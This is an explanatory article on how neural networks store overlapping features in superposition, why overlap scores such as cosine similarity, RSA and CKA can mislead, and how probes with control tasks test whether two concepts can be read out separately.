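The smallest interesting case has three features in two dimensions. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, illustrate it with colours. Red, green and blue get directions of length 1 at angles of 120 degrees to each other:

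red = (1, 0), green = (−½, √3/2), blue = (−½, −√3/2).

The inner product of any two of the three feature directions is −½, so each feature's reading is its own strength minus half the strengths of the other two. The ReLU then sets negative readings to zero.

| Strengths of red, green, blue | Readings | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 1, −½, −½ | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | ½, ½, −1 | ½, ½, 0 |
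| 1, 0.4, 0 | 0.8, −0.1, −0.7 | 0.8, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The decoder recovers a single active colour at its exact strength. It identifies two equally strong colours correctly, but recovers each at half its strength. Three equally strong colours cancel, so the output is the same as when no colour is active.

In the third row, the decoder misses the weak green, although the layer's activity still contains it. When at most two colours are present, subtracting the lowest reading from all three and multiplying the results by ⅔ recovers the true strengths. For the third row, subtracting −0.7 gives 1.5, 0.6 and 0, and multiplying by ⅔ gives 1, 0.4 and 0. The same rule corrects the second row. A researcher who had tried only the simple decoder would have wrongly concluded that the layer loses weak green when strong red is present.

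In the last row, all three colours together produce the point (0, 0), as does an empty input, so no calculation from that point can distinguish them. Unequal strengths can cause the same problem. Ivanitskiy and colleagues give the example of a dark red with strengths (⅓, 0, 0) and a salmon with strengths (1, ⅔, ⅔), which land on the same point. If at most two colours are ever present, the salmon never occurs and the point can only represent dark red.

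Much larger codes behave similarly. For features that are either on or off, Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove that a ReLU decoder can identify every set of up to roughly the square root of the number of neurons in active features, provided the features' directions are suitably spread out. If the active features are chosen at random, the decoder almost always succeeds with far larger sets, up to roughly the number of neurons divided by the logarithm of the number of features. Both limits omit constant factors. They differ because interference adds up instead of cancelling in a few unlucky combinations of features.

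The number of neurons needed to recover any k features that are active at once also depends on the decoder. Shi and colleagues find that this number grows nearly as fast as k² with a single linear decoder, but only about as fast as k, apart from a logarithmic factor, with a method that searches for a sparse set of features to fit the activity. The next layer of a network may be unable to perform such a search, so a researcher who uses it could find features that the network can't access, as Bricken and colleagues feared.

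### Two features in one number

Suppose "dog's head" and "car front" share a single number. If they have the same direction and scale, that number is h = f₁ + f₂, where f₁ and f₂ are their strengths. A dog's head of strength 1, a car front of strength 1, and half of each all give h = 1, so only the sum can be recovered from h. If nothing else in the layer distinguishes the two concepts, the model conflates them wherever they call for different answers.

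The scale matters as well as the direction. If both features are either fully present or absent, and the car front counts ten times as much as the dog's head, then h is 0, 1, 10 or 11, and each value corresponds to only one combination of features. This fails when strengths vary continuously, because a very strong dog's head feature could then produce the same value as a weak car front feature.

If the features get opposite directions instead, the number is h = f₁ − f₂. Shi and colleagues calculate how well this works when each feature is independently on with probability p. The decoder reads a positive number as a dog's head and a negative one as a car front. It makes a mistake only when both are present, because they cancel and h is zero, as it is when neither is present. If p is 0.05, that happens in one input out of 400, and R² for each feature is about 0.95. Storing one feature perfectly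 and always reporting the other as absent would produce ten times the total squared error. The best linear decoder does much worse, with an R² of ½ however rare the features are, because it can't set negative values to zero.

Training can keep two features distinct or merge them. Tom McGrath, a research scientist at DeepMind, solved the case of two features in one dimension exactly, in a comment published with the paper by Elhage and colleagues. When the features are rare, the best solution can give them opposite directions. When they are common and both important, another solution, which McGrath calls "confused feature", gives both nearly the same weight, about 1/√2. The network then outputs the average of the two features' strengths as its estimate of each. This is a reasonable guess if both are usually present, but it discards the difference between them. The network merged the features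 because this reduced its average error, even though they were independent in the data.

Lieberum's code, from the dispute over dog heads and car fronts, uses a single number in a different way. Let X be the strength of a car front and Y that of a dog's head, and suppose that exactly one of them occurs in each picture. Both strengths follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so a negative value means weaker than average. The network stores

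Z = X + μ if there is a car front, and Z = Y − μ if there is a dog's head,

where μ is a large constant. A later layer looks at the sign of Z. If Z is positive it reports a car front of strength Z − μ, and if Z is negative it reports a dog's head of strength Z + μ.

With μ = 5, the sign is wrong only if a feature's strength lies more than five standard deviations from its mean in the direction that flips the sign. The probability is about 0.00000029, or one in 3.5 million, for either feature, so the failure rate doesn't depend on which is more common. With μ = 2, the code would fail about once in 44 pictures. When it fails, the error is large. For example, a car front of strength −5.1 gives Z = −0.1, which decodes as a dog's head of strength 4.9. Otherwise, the decoder recovers both the kind of object and its exact strength.

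The two strengths have the same direction and scale in this code, as in the sum f₁ + f₂. The constant distinguishes them because it acts as an additional feature that indicates which object is present. A researcher who compared only how the number changes with each strength would find complete overlap.

If a picture contains both objects and the network applies both shifts, the shifts cancel and Z = X + Y. With X = 1 and Y = 0.5, Z is 1.5, and the decoder outputs a car front of strength −3.5 and no dog. A better decoder could take values between −2.5 and 2.5 to mean that both are present. If the strengths are independent, it would detect about 92% of such pictures and misclassify a single object as a pair only about 0.6% of the time. But it still could not determine how much of Z comes from the dog and how much from the car.

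### Features that tend to occur together

Features in real data are rarely independent. Pictures that show fur usually show ears and eyes too, and a word in one language rarely appears in a sentence in another. Elhage and colleagues found that training arranges features according to such patterns. Features that never occur together tend to get opposite directions, because their interference does little harm. Features that often occur together get perpendicular directions if there is room. If there is less room, they end up close together, so that each raises the other's reading instead of lowering it.

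With even less room, the two merge. The researchers trained small networks on three pairs of features in two dimensions. The features in each pair were always present or absent together, though their strengths, a and b, varied independently. When the features were rare, the six directions formed a hexagon with each pair side by side. As the features became more common, each pair gradually collapsed into a single direction that carried (a + b)/√2, and the network dropped the difference (a − b)/√2.

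The collapsed network can no longer tell two distinct features apart, but this was hardly visible in its training data because one feature never appeared without the other. Given an input with a = 1 and b = 0, it would output both at half strength. Concepts are therefore most likely to merge when they nearly always occur together, which also makes the merging hard to notice in ordinary data. Weight and density are a similar case for a child whose world consists of steel and Styrofoam.

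Prieto and colleagues studied overlap between features with realistic correlations. They recorded which of 10,000 common words occurred in each of about 1.6 million Wikipedia passages, and trained a network to compress each list of words into a few hundred dimensions and reconstruct it. Words that occur together got overlapping directions, and the interference between them was often useful. For example, "December" raises the network's output for "Christmas", which helps when both are in the passage. If all twelve months are present, their effects on that output nearly cancel, so the network doesn't wrongly add "Christmas" to a list of months.

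The months also overlap, and their directions form a rough circle that follows the calendar. None of these directions is perpendicular to the others, but a linear decoder recovers the months with an R² of 0.98. This is strong evidence that related concepts can overlap substantially and still be easy to separate. Many rarer words need a nonlinear decoder. In a network with 800 dimensions, under a lenient standard for recovery, 522 of the most frequent words were in linear superposition, and 4,073 words needed a nonlinear decoder.

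The network comes closer to losing the word "Beatles". It hardly registers the word in isolation, with an R² near zero. In real passages R² rises above 0.5, because the network partly infers the word from the surnames of the band's members and other related words. Context improved the reconstruction in 81% of the test passages that contained "Beatles". When the related words appear without it, the ReLU and the negative constant suppress false positives, so the network does not simply equate the band with its members. Still, the network would probably hardly register the word in a passage that mentioned the Beatles but nothing else about them.

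Directions can also resemble each other because the things they represent are similar, even without correlation or crowding. Prieto and colleagues trained a network to say where one American city lies relative to another, for instance that Seattle is north-west of Denver. No pair of cities appeared more than once, so the cities had no pattern of occurring together. The network learned something close to a map, and a linear decoder could read the coordinates even of cities it had not been fitted on. Accuracy fell from 98% to 93% when the researchers kept only the part of the activity that carried the coordinates, and to 22% when they removed that part, which is about the rate for guessing among four quadrants. Neighbouring cities have similar activity in such a network because they are in similar places. The overlap carries information about where the cities are, so removing it would make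 the network worse at its task.

The methods researchers use to find features can also mix features that the network itself keeps separate. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) argues that sparse autoencoders mix features that often occur together, even if those features are uncorrelated. For example, two independent features that each appear in half of all inputs are uncorrelated, but they occur together in a quarter of inputs. An autoencoder might represent both with a single direction even though the network represents them separately.

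### Which combinations become indistinguishable

We can use linear algebra to find what any such code loses. Two combinations of feature strengths, f and f′, produce the same activity when Wf = Wf′, or equivalently W(f − f′) = 0. If there are more features than dimensions, some nonzero changes to the strengths always satisfy this equation and so leave the activity unchanged. These changes are easy to write down for the small codes above.

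| Code | Change that leaves the activity the same | What becomes indistinguishable |
|---|---|---|
| A and B in the same direction | More of A and equally less of B | A and B |
| A and B in opposite directions | Equally more of both | Both together and neither |
| A, B and C at 120 degrees | Equally more of all three | All three together and none |

The overlap between A and B is 1 when a code gives them the same direction and −1 when it gives them opposite directions. Both values have the maximum magnitude for directions of length 1, so any score that ignores the sign rates them as equal. Yet the first code merges A with B, while the second keeps them as far apart as a single number allows. This proves that overlap does not entail conflation. The proof applies to any pair of concepts that a network stores in this way, however closely their directions line up, as long as the activity still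 differs in some way when A replaces B.

The table also shows why recoverability depends on which features occur together. Without noise, a perfect decoder exists exactly when no two combinations that occur produce the same activity. Two combinations of the three colours produce the same activity only if they differ by the same amount in all three strengths. Because strengths can't be negative, at least one of the two must contain all three colours. So if no picture contains more than two colours, every combination can be recovered. Adding pictures with all three creates combinations that share the same activity, even though the weights haven't changed.

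The existence of a perfect decoder doesn't show that the network has one, since later layers can ignore a difference in activity.

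## Measuring overlap, and what the scores leave out

Researchers who suspect that a network has merged two concepts usually start by measuring how much the concepts' representations overlap. Of the four common scores, cosine similarity and the fraction of shared active neurons compare two concepts inside one network, while representational similarity analysis and centred kernel alignment compare whole systems, such as two networks or a network and a brain.

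### Scores for two concepts

Cosine similarity is the inner product of two patterns divided by the product of their lengths:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|).

Cosine similarity is 1 if the patterns point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. A score means little without a baseline, the value that unrelated patterns would get. To find the baseline for random directions, suppose the first direction lies along one of d axes. The second has d coordinates whose squares add up to 1, so each square averages 1/d. The cosine is the second direction's coordinate along the first direction's axis, so its typical size is 1/√d.

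In Gemma 2B, a Google language model with 2,048 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions typically has a magnitude of about 0.022. A cosine of 0.1 between two concepts chosen in advance would be surprising. But 1,000 concepts form 499,500 pairs, and the largest cosine among that many random pairs would be about 0.1.

Researchers also apply the formula to a layer's activity on two inputs, where the baseline can be much higher. A layer that ends in a ReLU has no negative activations, so the cosine between two of its patterns can't be negative. If the numbers going into the ReLU are independent and follow a normal distribution centred on zero, two unrelated patterns in a large layer have a cosine of about 1/π, or 0.32. Subtracting each neuron's average activation first lowers this to about zero.

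The share of active neurons, or Jaccard overlap, is

J = (neurons active for both inputs) / (neurons active for at least one).

The overlap score depends on which neurons count as active. If a neuron is active when it exceeds the layer's median for that input, two unrelated inputs will both activate about a quarter of the neurons, and about three-quarters will be active for at least one input, so the baseline overlap is about ⅓. Some researchers ignore the sign of the activation, so a neuron that goes far below zero for dogs and far above zero for cars counts as shared, even though its sign distinguishes them.

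### Scores for whole systems

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) starts by giving two systems the same set of inputs. For each system, the researcher measures how different its activity is for every pair of inputs and puts the results in a square table, which *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* calls a representational dissimilarity matrix. The RSA score is the correlation between the two tables. If r and s list the dissimilarities in the two systems, the score is

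RSA = Cov(r, s) / √(Var(r) Var(s)).

The method compares tables rather than activity, so nobody has to work out which neuron in one system corresponds to which in the other. *Representational geometry* presents this as the method's main convenience.

A high RSA score reveals little about any particular pair of concepts. Suppose one network's activity for dogs is 0.2 away from its activity for cats and 0.9 away from its activity for cars, and cats and cars are 0.8 apart. In a second network, the same three distances are 0, 0.9 and 0.9. The RSA score between the two networks is 0.99, even though the second has identical activity for dogs and cats, so none of its later layers can distinguish them.

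Centred kernel alignment (CKA) comes from Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*. Let X be a table of one system's activations, with a row for each input and a column for each neuron, and let Y be the same for the other system. After subtracting each column's average, the linear version is

CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖ ‖ means the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The table XᵀY records how strongly each neuron in one system varies with each neuron in the other. The score runs from 0 to 1 and, as *The Geometry of Updates* (2026) notes, it stays the same if someone rotates a system's activity or rescales all of it equally. It can change if a network merely duplicates some of its neurons or scales them unequally, according to *Contravariance Theory* (2026), even though the next layer could easily compensate.

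CKA can also be high for unrelated systems when there are few inputs. If two systems each have p neurons whose activations are independent random numbers, their CKA on n inputs is about p/(n + p), which is 0.91 for 1,000 neurons and 100 inputs. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes a corrected version that gives values near zero in such cases.

### Right angles in random data

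One dispute about baselines concerns how language models arrange categories such as "animal" and "mammal". At its last step, a language model compares its activity with an output vector for each token, and tokens that match better become more likely. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) took 957 categories from WordNet, a database that arranges English words from general to specific. They estimated a vector for each category from the output vectors of its words. In Gemma 2B, the vector for a narrow category was roughly the vector for the broader one plus another vector at right angles to it. Sibling categories such as mammals, birds and fish formed the corners of a simple shape.

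In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a critique published at the ICLR conference in 2025, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues ran the same code on nonsense categories, including one that contained "toaster", "penguin", "jelly", "cactus" and "submarine". The nonsense categories had the same right angles and formed the same shapes. The animal categories also kept these angles and shapes when the researchers replaced the model's output vectors with random, untrained ones.

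The critique blames a preparatory step called whitening, which shifts and stretches the output vectors until their coordinates are uncorrelated and equally variable. In a model with at least as many dimensions as tokens, whitening can make all the output vectors exactly perpendicular. Golechha and colleagues imagine a vocabulary of six letters, in which a, b and c are "bleggs" and a alone is a "lant". If the letters have perpendicular vectors of length 1, the vector for each category is the average of its members:

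blegg = (a + b + c)/3, and lant − blegg = (2a − b − c)/3.

The inner product of these two is (2 − 1 − 1)/9 = 0. The refinement is perpendicular to the broader category simply because every lant is a blegg, even though both categories are invented. Gemma has about 256,000 tokens and only 2,048 dimensions, so its output vectors can't all be perpendicular, but most of them can come close.

Park replied on LessWrong that the original experiments had lacked baselines, and described new experiments. When the researchers replaced the true broader category with a random one, the right angles disappeared. When they shuffled the output vectors among the words, the right angles remained, because the mammal words were still a subset of the animal words. They then broke this nesting by estimating each category from a separate random 70% of its words. The right angles remained in the real model but not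 in the shuffled one, where the cosine was around −0.2, nine times the typical chance value.

So the critique was right about the original plots, but some of the geometry depends on what the words mean. Park also recalculated one of the critique's examples and found a cosine of 0.22 between "joy" and "sadness", ten times the typical chance value for a pair of opposites. Since both are emotions, this overlap is no reason to suspect that Gemma mistakes one for the other.

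A pattern that passes these controls may still have a simple cause. In *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, Nava and Wyart (2026) constructed vectors using only a rule that words closer in WordNet occur near each other more often. These vectors had almost the same right angles, and a baseline with shuffled categories did not. The geometry is real, but a model could have it without any special machinery for reasoning about categories.

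### Same behaviour, different representations

A score can be far from chance and still not describe what the network does. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) proves this for two-layer linear networks, which only multiply and add. Such a network turns an input x into hidden activity W₁x and then into the output W₂W₁x, where W₁ and W₂ are tables of weights. If Q is any square table of numbers that has an inverse, replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ changes the hidden activity to QW₁x, but the output stays the same because Q⁻¹ and Q cancel.

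For a small example, let "cat" be (1, 0) and "car" be (0, 1), and suppose the network should output whatever it receives.

| Network | Hidden activity for cat | Hidden activity for car | Cosine | Output for cat | Output for car |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Second | (1, 0) | (1, 0.1) | 0.995 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Third | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |

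The second network's last layer computes one output by subtracting ten times the second hidden activation from the first, and the other by multiplying the second activation by ten. It never confuses cats with cars, even though their representations have a cosine of 0.995. The third network has the same hidden activity as the first, but its last layer adds the two activations together. It therefore conflates cats with cars, giving the same answer for both, although their representations don't overlap.

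Braun and colleagues found one important exception. The second network depends on a small difference that it multiplies by ten, so small errors in its weights do a lot of damage. They show that random errors in the weights raise the expected loss in proportion to

‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖²,

plus a constant, where X is the table of inputs and the errors in each layer are suitably scaled. For the first network this sum is 2 + 2 = 4. For the second it is 2.01 + 201, or about 203, so it is some fifty times more sensitive.

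In networks that minimise this sum, the training data completely determine the similarities between hidden patterns. If no input is a weighted sum of the others, the formula implies that two inputs produce the same hidden activity only when the task requires the same output for both. Overlap in such a network is therefore informative about function, but only for the task it was trained on. Neither robustness to input noise nor good performance on new data has this effect.

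Only experiments can show whether a large network is robust enough for the exception to apply. Training often favours small weights, which makes this more likely. But in a ReLU network trained to recognise handwritten digits, the researchers could rearrange the hidden activity for 1,024 images until it formed a picture of two elephants, without changing the network's answer to any training image. They also tested the exception in networks of this kind by adding noise to the weights. Versions with rescaled, useless or duplicated neurons all deteriorated faster than the original network, much as the theory predicts. Duplication did less harm than the other changes because the errors partly averaged out.

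### Same features, different scores

Superposition also distorts comparisons between whole systems. Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, considered two networks that represent exactly the same n features in m neurons, but with different directions. If the features are uncorrelated and equally variable, then with many inputs RSA and linear CKA both approach

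score ≈ (sum of the products of matching entries of G and H) / (‖G‖ ‖H‖).

G is the table of inner products between the first network's feature directions, and H is the same table for the second. The formula no longer includes the features themselves, only how each network arranges them.

When each network chooses its directions at random, the score for n features stored in m neurons is roughly m/(m + n). Two networks that store the same 1,000 features in 100 neurons would score about 0.09, even though a suitable decoder could recover the features from either one if few are active at a time. The score can also rank pairs of networks in the wrong order. Two networks that each store 1,000 features in 500 neurons, but have only half of those features in common, would score about 0.17 by the same calculation, almost twice as high as the first pair, which has all its features in common. Liu and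 colleagues found such reversals in simulations.

They then tried to undo the distortion with sparse autoencoders. On artificial data, comparing the recovered features instead of the raw activity restored most of the lost similarity. The same comparison usually gave higher scores for pairs of real image models too, including DINO and CLIP. That result is weaker evidence of superposition, because training rewarded these autoencoders for predicting one model's activity from the other's, and that alone could have produced some of the improvement.

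### Shared words and shared meanings

In *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, Iyad Ait Hou and Rebecca Hwa compared sentences in four ways to measure how much of the overlap inside language models comes from shared words and how much from shared meanings.

| | Same meaning | Different meaning |
|---|---|---|
| **Same word** | "bank" (lender) in two sentences | "bank" (lender) and "bank" (riverside) |
| **Different word** | a word and its synonym | two unrelated words |

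The sentences came from SemCor, a collection in which people have labelled the meaning of each word. The researchers chose 407 nouns and verbs with two clearly different senses, and recorded the activity of each layer's neurons at those words in nine models with between 110 million and 70 billion parameters.

In all nine models, two senses of the same word overlapped more than two words with the same meaning. In the largest model, LLaMA-2-70B, the average cosine was 0.117 for two senses of the same word and 0.076 for two words with the same meaning. The result also held when the researchers measured overlap by the share of active neurons, and when they tested three of the models on a second set of sentences from Wikipedia.

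To compare the two influences, they calculated

R = (same word, different meaning − different word, same meaning) / (same word, same meaning − different word, different meaning),

where each phrase stands for the average overlap in that condition. If a shared word adds w to the overlap and a shared meaning adds s, this is (w − s)/(w + s). In GPT-2, R fell from 0.74 in the first layer to 0.29 in the last, so the word's share of the total, w/(w + s), fell from 87% to about 65%.

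The basic finding seems solid, with two qualifications. Only 251 of the words had synonyms available, although the other words didn't differ noticeably in how far their two senses diverged. Synonyms also rarely mean exactly the same thing, which would lower the overlap for shared meaning and make the word itself seem more important than it is.

The explanation is less secure. Ait Hou and Hwa argue that the models don't merely inherit the effect from their input, citing values of R for the raw token vectors, before any layer has processed them. These range from 0.71 to almost 0.9. But GPT-2's baseline is 0.71, and only its first layer exceeds it, by about 0.02. R falls to 0.63 in the next layer. In BERT and ELECTRA, two models that read text in both directions, no layer exceeds the baseline. These numbers better fit a simpler account, in which the two senses of "bank" start with the same vector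 because they are the same token, and the layers gradually separate them.

The more relevant comparison for conflation is between pairs of uses of "bank" with the same sense and pairs with different senses. Overlap was higher for the same-sense pairs at every layer of every model, so the activity differs between senses even where most of the overlap comes from the word.

Sparse autoencoders did not remove the effect. In GPT-2 and Pythia-410M, between 18% and 36% of the directions active for an ambiguous word responded about equally to both senses. Using four times as many directions in GPT-2 hardly changed this. The researchers say these directions represent the form of a word, but their main example can't represent the form of any one word. It responded to both senses of 232 different words, including "foot", "church" and "dance", and was active on 47.5% of all inputs. It probably tracks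 something much more general that both senses of a word would naturally share.

The researchers also called a GPT-2 neuron sense-selective if its average activation differed between the senses by more than two standard deviations, and sense-blind if the difference was under half a standard deviation and the neuron was fairly active. Fewer than 1% were sense-selective. Probes, small classifiers trained on the activity, identified the correct sense 91% of the time from sense-selective neurons and 42% from sense-blind ones, compared with about 50% for guessing.

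Neurons outside the tiny selective group also carry the meaning. Randomly chosen neurons gave 69%. In a separate test on 20 words, the selective group was the top quarter of neurons and reached 90%, while the sense-blind neurons reached 84%. Many small differences, each too weak to make a neuron selective, can add up to a clear distinction.

Another experiment ablated 142 neurons at a time by replacing their activations with their averages, and measured the change in perplexity. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens a model is choosing among, so an increase means worse predictions.

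| Neurons ablated in GPT-2 | Change on sentences with sense A | Change on sentences with sense B |
|---|---|---|
| Selective for sense A | +0.55 | −0.10 |
| Selective for sense B | +0.10 | +2.62 |
| Sense-blind | −0.07 | +0.17 |
| Random | −0.64 | −0.32 |

According to the paper, ablating selective neurons was 6.6 times as specific to one sense as ablating sense-blind neurons, but most of this comes from sense B. For sense A, the damage of 0.55 is smaller than the change of 0.64 from ablating random neurons, which for some reason improved the predictions. A better result is that GPT-2's accuracy at choosing words that fit the sense, normally 73%, fell by 8 points without the selective neurons and by less than 1 point without the sense-blind ones. The contrast was weaker in larger models. Ablating selective neurons disturbed the output three to five times as much as ablating the comparison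 groups in models with up to 345 million parameters, including GPT-2, but only 1.2 to 2.1 times as much in models with 12 to 13 billion.

The practical effects were modest. When the researchers corrected the usual measure of polysemantic neurons for word form, 6.5% to 10.4% of the flagged neurons lost that label, which they consider a conservative estimate. When they restricted an edit of the model's knowledge to sense-selective neurons, a score for how well the edit preserved the word's other sense rose from 0.519 to 0.540.

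### Choosing which pairs to test

A set of 1,000 concepts has 499,500 pairs, too many to test carefully, but overlap scores are a quick way to choose where to start. The best candidates are pairs that overlap much more than similar pairs do. "Joy" and "sadness" should be compared with other pairs of emotions rather than with random directions, and two senses of "bank" should be compared with two uses of the same sense. A high score by that standard is a reason to test whether the network can separate the two concepts, and whether it does. A pair with a low score should still be tested if confusing the two concepts would cause serious problems, because the third network in the example above would pass any check on its hidden activity and still give the same answer for cats and cars.

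## Testing whether two concepts can be read out separately

After choosing a pair of concepts, a researcher can train a probe to tell them apart from a layer's activity. The simplest kind, a linear probe, computes a score

s = w · h + b,

where h is the activity, w contains one weight for each neuron and b is a constant. A positive score means concept A and a negative score means concept B. Training adjusts w and b to fit labelled examples and leaves the network itself unchanged. Neuroscientists use the same method on brain scans. As *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) points out, though, each point in such a scan averages over hundreds of thousands of neurons, whereas in a language model a researcher can read every activation.

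Researchers test a probe on new examples because a good score on the training examples means little. A probe on 2,048 neurons has 2,049 adjustable numbers, which is normally enough to fit any labels on 2,049 examples. Many researchers report AUROC, the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen example of A a higher score than a randomly chosen example of B. AUROC is 1 for a perfect probe and 0.5 for guessing. A value near 0 means that the probe ranks almost every pair the wrong way round, which is very unlikely unless it has picked up a real difference.

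### What success and failure mean

If a probe succeeds on new examples, the layer's activity differs systematically between A and B, so the layer hasn't merged them. But later layers may ignore the difference, as in the earlier example of a network that gives the same answer for cats and cars even though its hidden activity separates them. What a probe reads best and what affects the output most also differ in real language models. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) reports that, in every model it tested, the best direction for reading a concept was not the one that changed the output most when researchers pushed the activity along it.

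A probe can also separate two concepts by recognising the words used for them, even in a model that treats those words as synonyms. This could happen if every training sentence about heat contains the word "heat" and every one about temperature contains the word "temperature". Testing the probe on new sentences with the same vocabulary wouldn't reveal the problem, but testing it on sentences about melting ice and thermometers that avoid both words might.

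Failure is harder to interpret, because the activity may separate the concepts in a form that the probe can't express. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) found that the language models GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week as points around a circle. If the seven points are evenly spaced, a linear probe trained to predict the day's number, from 1 for Monday to 7 for Sunday, can reach an R² of at most 0.66, because Sunday is next to Monday on the circle but six steps away on the scale. Yet each point corresponds to exactly one day, and a linear probe for "Wednesday or not" would be perfect, because a straight line can separate any one point from the other six.

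One remedy is to let the data determine which properties a linear probe should look for. Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, does this for concepts with a continuous value z, such as a year. The method searches for the function f and the weights w that minimise the average of

(f(z) − w · h − b)²,

with penalties that keep f smooth and w small. It requires f to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, since otherwise f = 0 would win trivially. It then looks for a second function uncorrelated with the first, and so on. Modell applied it to Llama 2-7B, using the names of 29,503 songs, films and books released between 1950 and 2020. The activity turned out to encode several functions of the release date, some of them more precisely than the date itself, and together they roughly separated the decades. A researcher who had only tried to predict the year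 would have missed much of this.

Another remedy is to use a more powerful probe. *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024) trained probes to read what a character in a story believes and, separately, what an all-seeing observer would believe. Linear probes worked to varying degrees, and small neural networks with 256 hidden units did better overall. But a powerful probe may learn to do the task itself.

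### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much of a probe's success could come from the probe's own learning. They trained probes on ELMo, an early language model, to label each word with one of 45 parts of speech. For comparison, they also trained probes on a control task in which each word in the vocabulary gets a random label and keeps it wherever it appears, so "cat" might always be a verb. Grammar doesn't help with this task, so the probe has to recognise each word and memorise its label. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

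| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, first layer | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| 1,000 hidden units, first layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| 10 hidden units, first layer | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |
| Linear, second layer | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |

The probe with 1,000 hidden units could memorise nearly everything, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence of how ELMo represents grammar. The last row matters when comparing layers. Judged by accuracy alone, the first layer represents parts of speech slightly better than the second, but this may be because individual words are easier to identify from the first layer.

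According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, low selectivity means that we can't tell what the probe relied on. It doesn't prove that the information is missing. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects to the design of the control task. A word such as "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but in the control task it always has the same label, so a probe can do no better than memorise each word's label. This is a fair criticism of selectivity as a general measure of a probe's quality, but it matters less if we use the control task only to check for one shortcut, recognising the word.

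Other shortcuts need their own controls. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which internal states from a model's step-by-step reasoning would help it answer without that reasoning. Early states helped more often than late ones, so a probe could do well by recognising how early a state came in the reasoning. To control for this, the researchers trained other probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. The real probes beat these controls in all 50 cases, by an average of 0.28 AUROC in one model and 0.26 in the other.

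A third kind of control replaces the network with an untrained one. Hewitt and Liang found that a linear probe could identify parts of speech 96.3% of the time from a version of ELMo whose context-processing layers had random weights, because the word alone usually gives the answer away. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) got a different result for truth in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, where they trained four kinds of probe to separate true from false statements about animals. Every probe reached an AUROC of 1.0 with the trained weights of Llama 3.1 8B but scored between 0.50 and 0.58 with random weights, so the probes did not construct the distinction from the words alone.

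### Training in one condition and testing in another

Even a linear probe that passes these controls may have learned a list of special cases. *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex* (Bernardi, Benna and colleagues, 2020) introduced a test for this in a study of monkeys. On each trial, a monkey saw one of four images and had to either release a button or keep holding it. Correct responses to two of the images earned a reward. Every 50 to 70 trials, the rules for all four images switched without warning between two sets, which the researchers call contexts. The four images and two contexts made eight conditions.

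The researchers recorded 1,378 neurons in three brain areas and trained linear probes to identify the context. An ordinary test applies the probe to new trials from the same eight conditions it was trained on. A stricter test trains the probe on only some of the conditions, such as those with a reward, and applies it to the others. In one part of the prefrontal cortex, just after the image appeared, the probe identified the context about 90% of the time in the ordinary test but did no better than chance in the stricter one. The activity distinguished every condition from every other, so a probe could learn which ones belonged to which context, but what it learned did not carry over to new conditions. In another part of the prefrontal cortex, just before the image appeared, the probe identified the context about 80% of the time in the stricter test.

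The same study shows this more clearly in an artificial network. Bernardi and colleagues trained the network on handwritten digits from 1 to 8 to report whether each was odd or even and whether it was larger than 4. Eight digits can be divided into two groups of four in 35 ways. Linear probes could learn all 35 groupings almost perfectly from the last hidden layer, including arbitrary ones such as {1, 4, 6, 7} against {2, 3, 5, 8}. Only the two groupings that the network was trained on carried over reliably to digits left out of the probe's training. Success on the ordinary probe test is therefore not enough to credit a network with a concept.

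The stricter test may also be more closely related to behaviour. When the monkeys made mistakes, the probes' ability to carry the context over to new conditions dropped in all three brain areas, while ordinary accuracy showed no significant drop. This is only a correlation, and the ordinary results were noisier on the few error trials, so a real drop in ordinary accuracy could have gone unnoticed.

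But transfer from one concept to another doesn't show that a network has merged them. Suppose a two-neuron layer represents four short statements as follows.

| Statement | First neuron | Second neuron |
|---|---|---|
| "It is large" | 1 | 1 |
| "It is small" | −1 | 1 |
| "It is heavy" | 1 | −1 |
| "It is light" | −1 | −1 |

A probe trained to separate "large" from "small" will rely on the first neuron, and it will also separate "heavy" from "light" perfectly, because size and weight share the network's abstract code for "more" and "less". The two concepts remain separable, since a second probe can use the second neuron to tell whether the statement is about size or weight.

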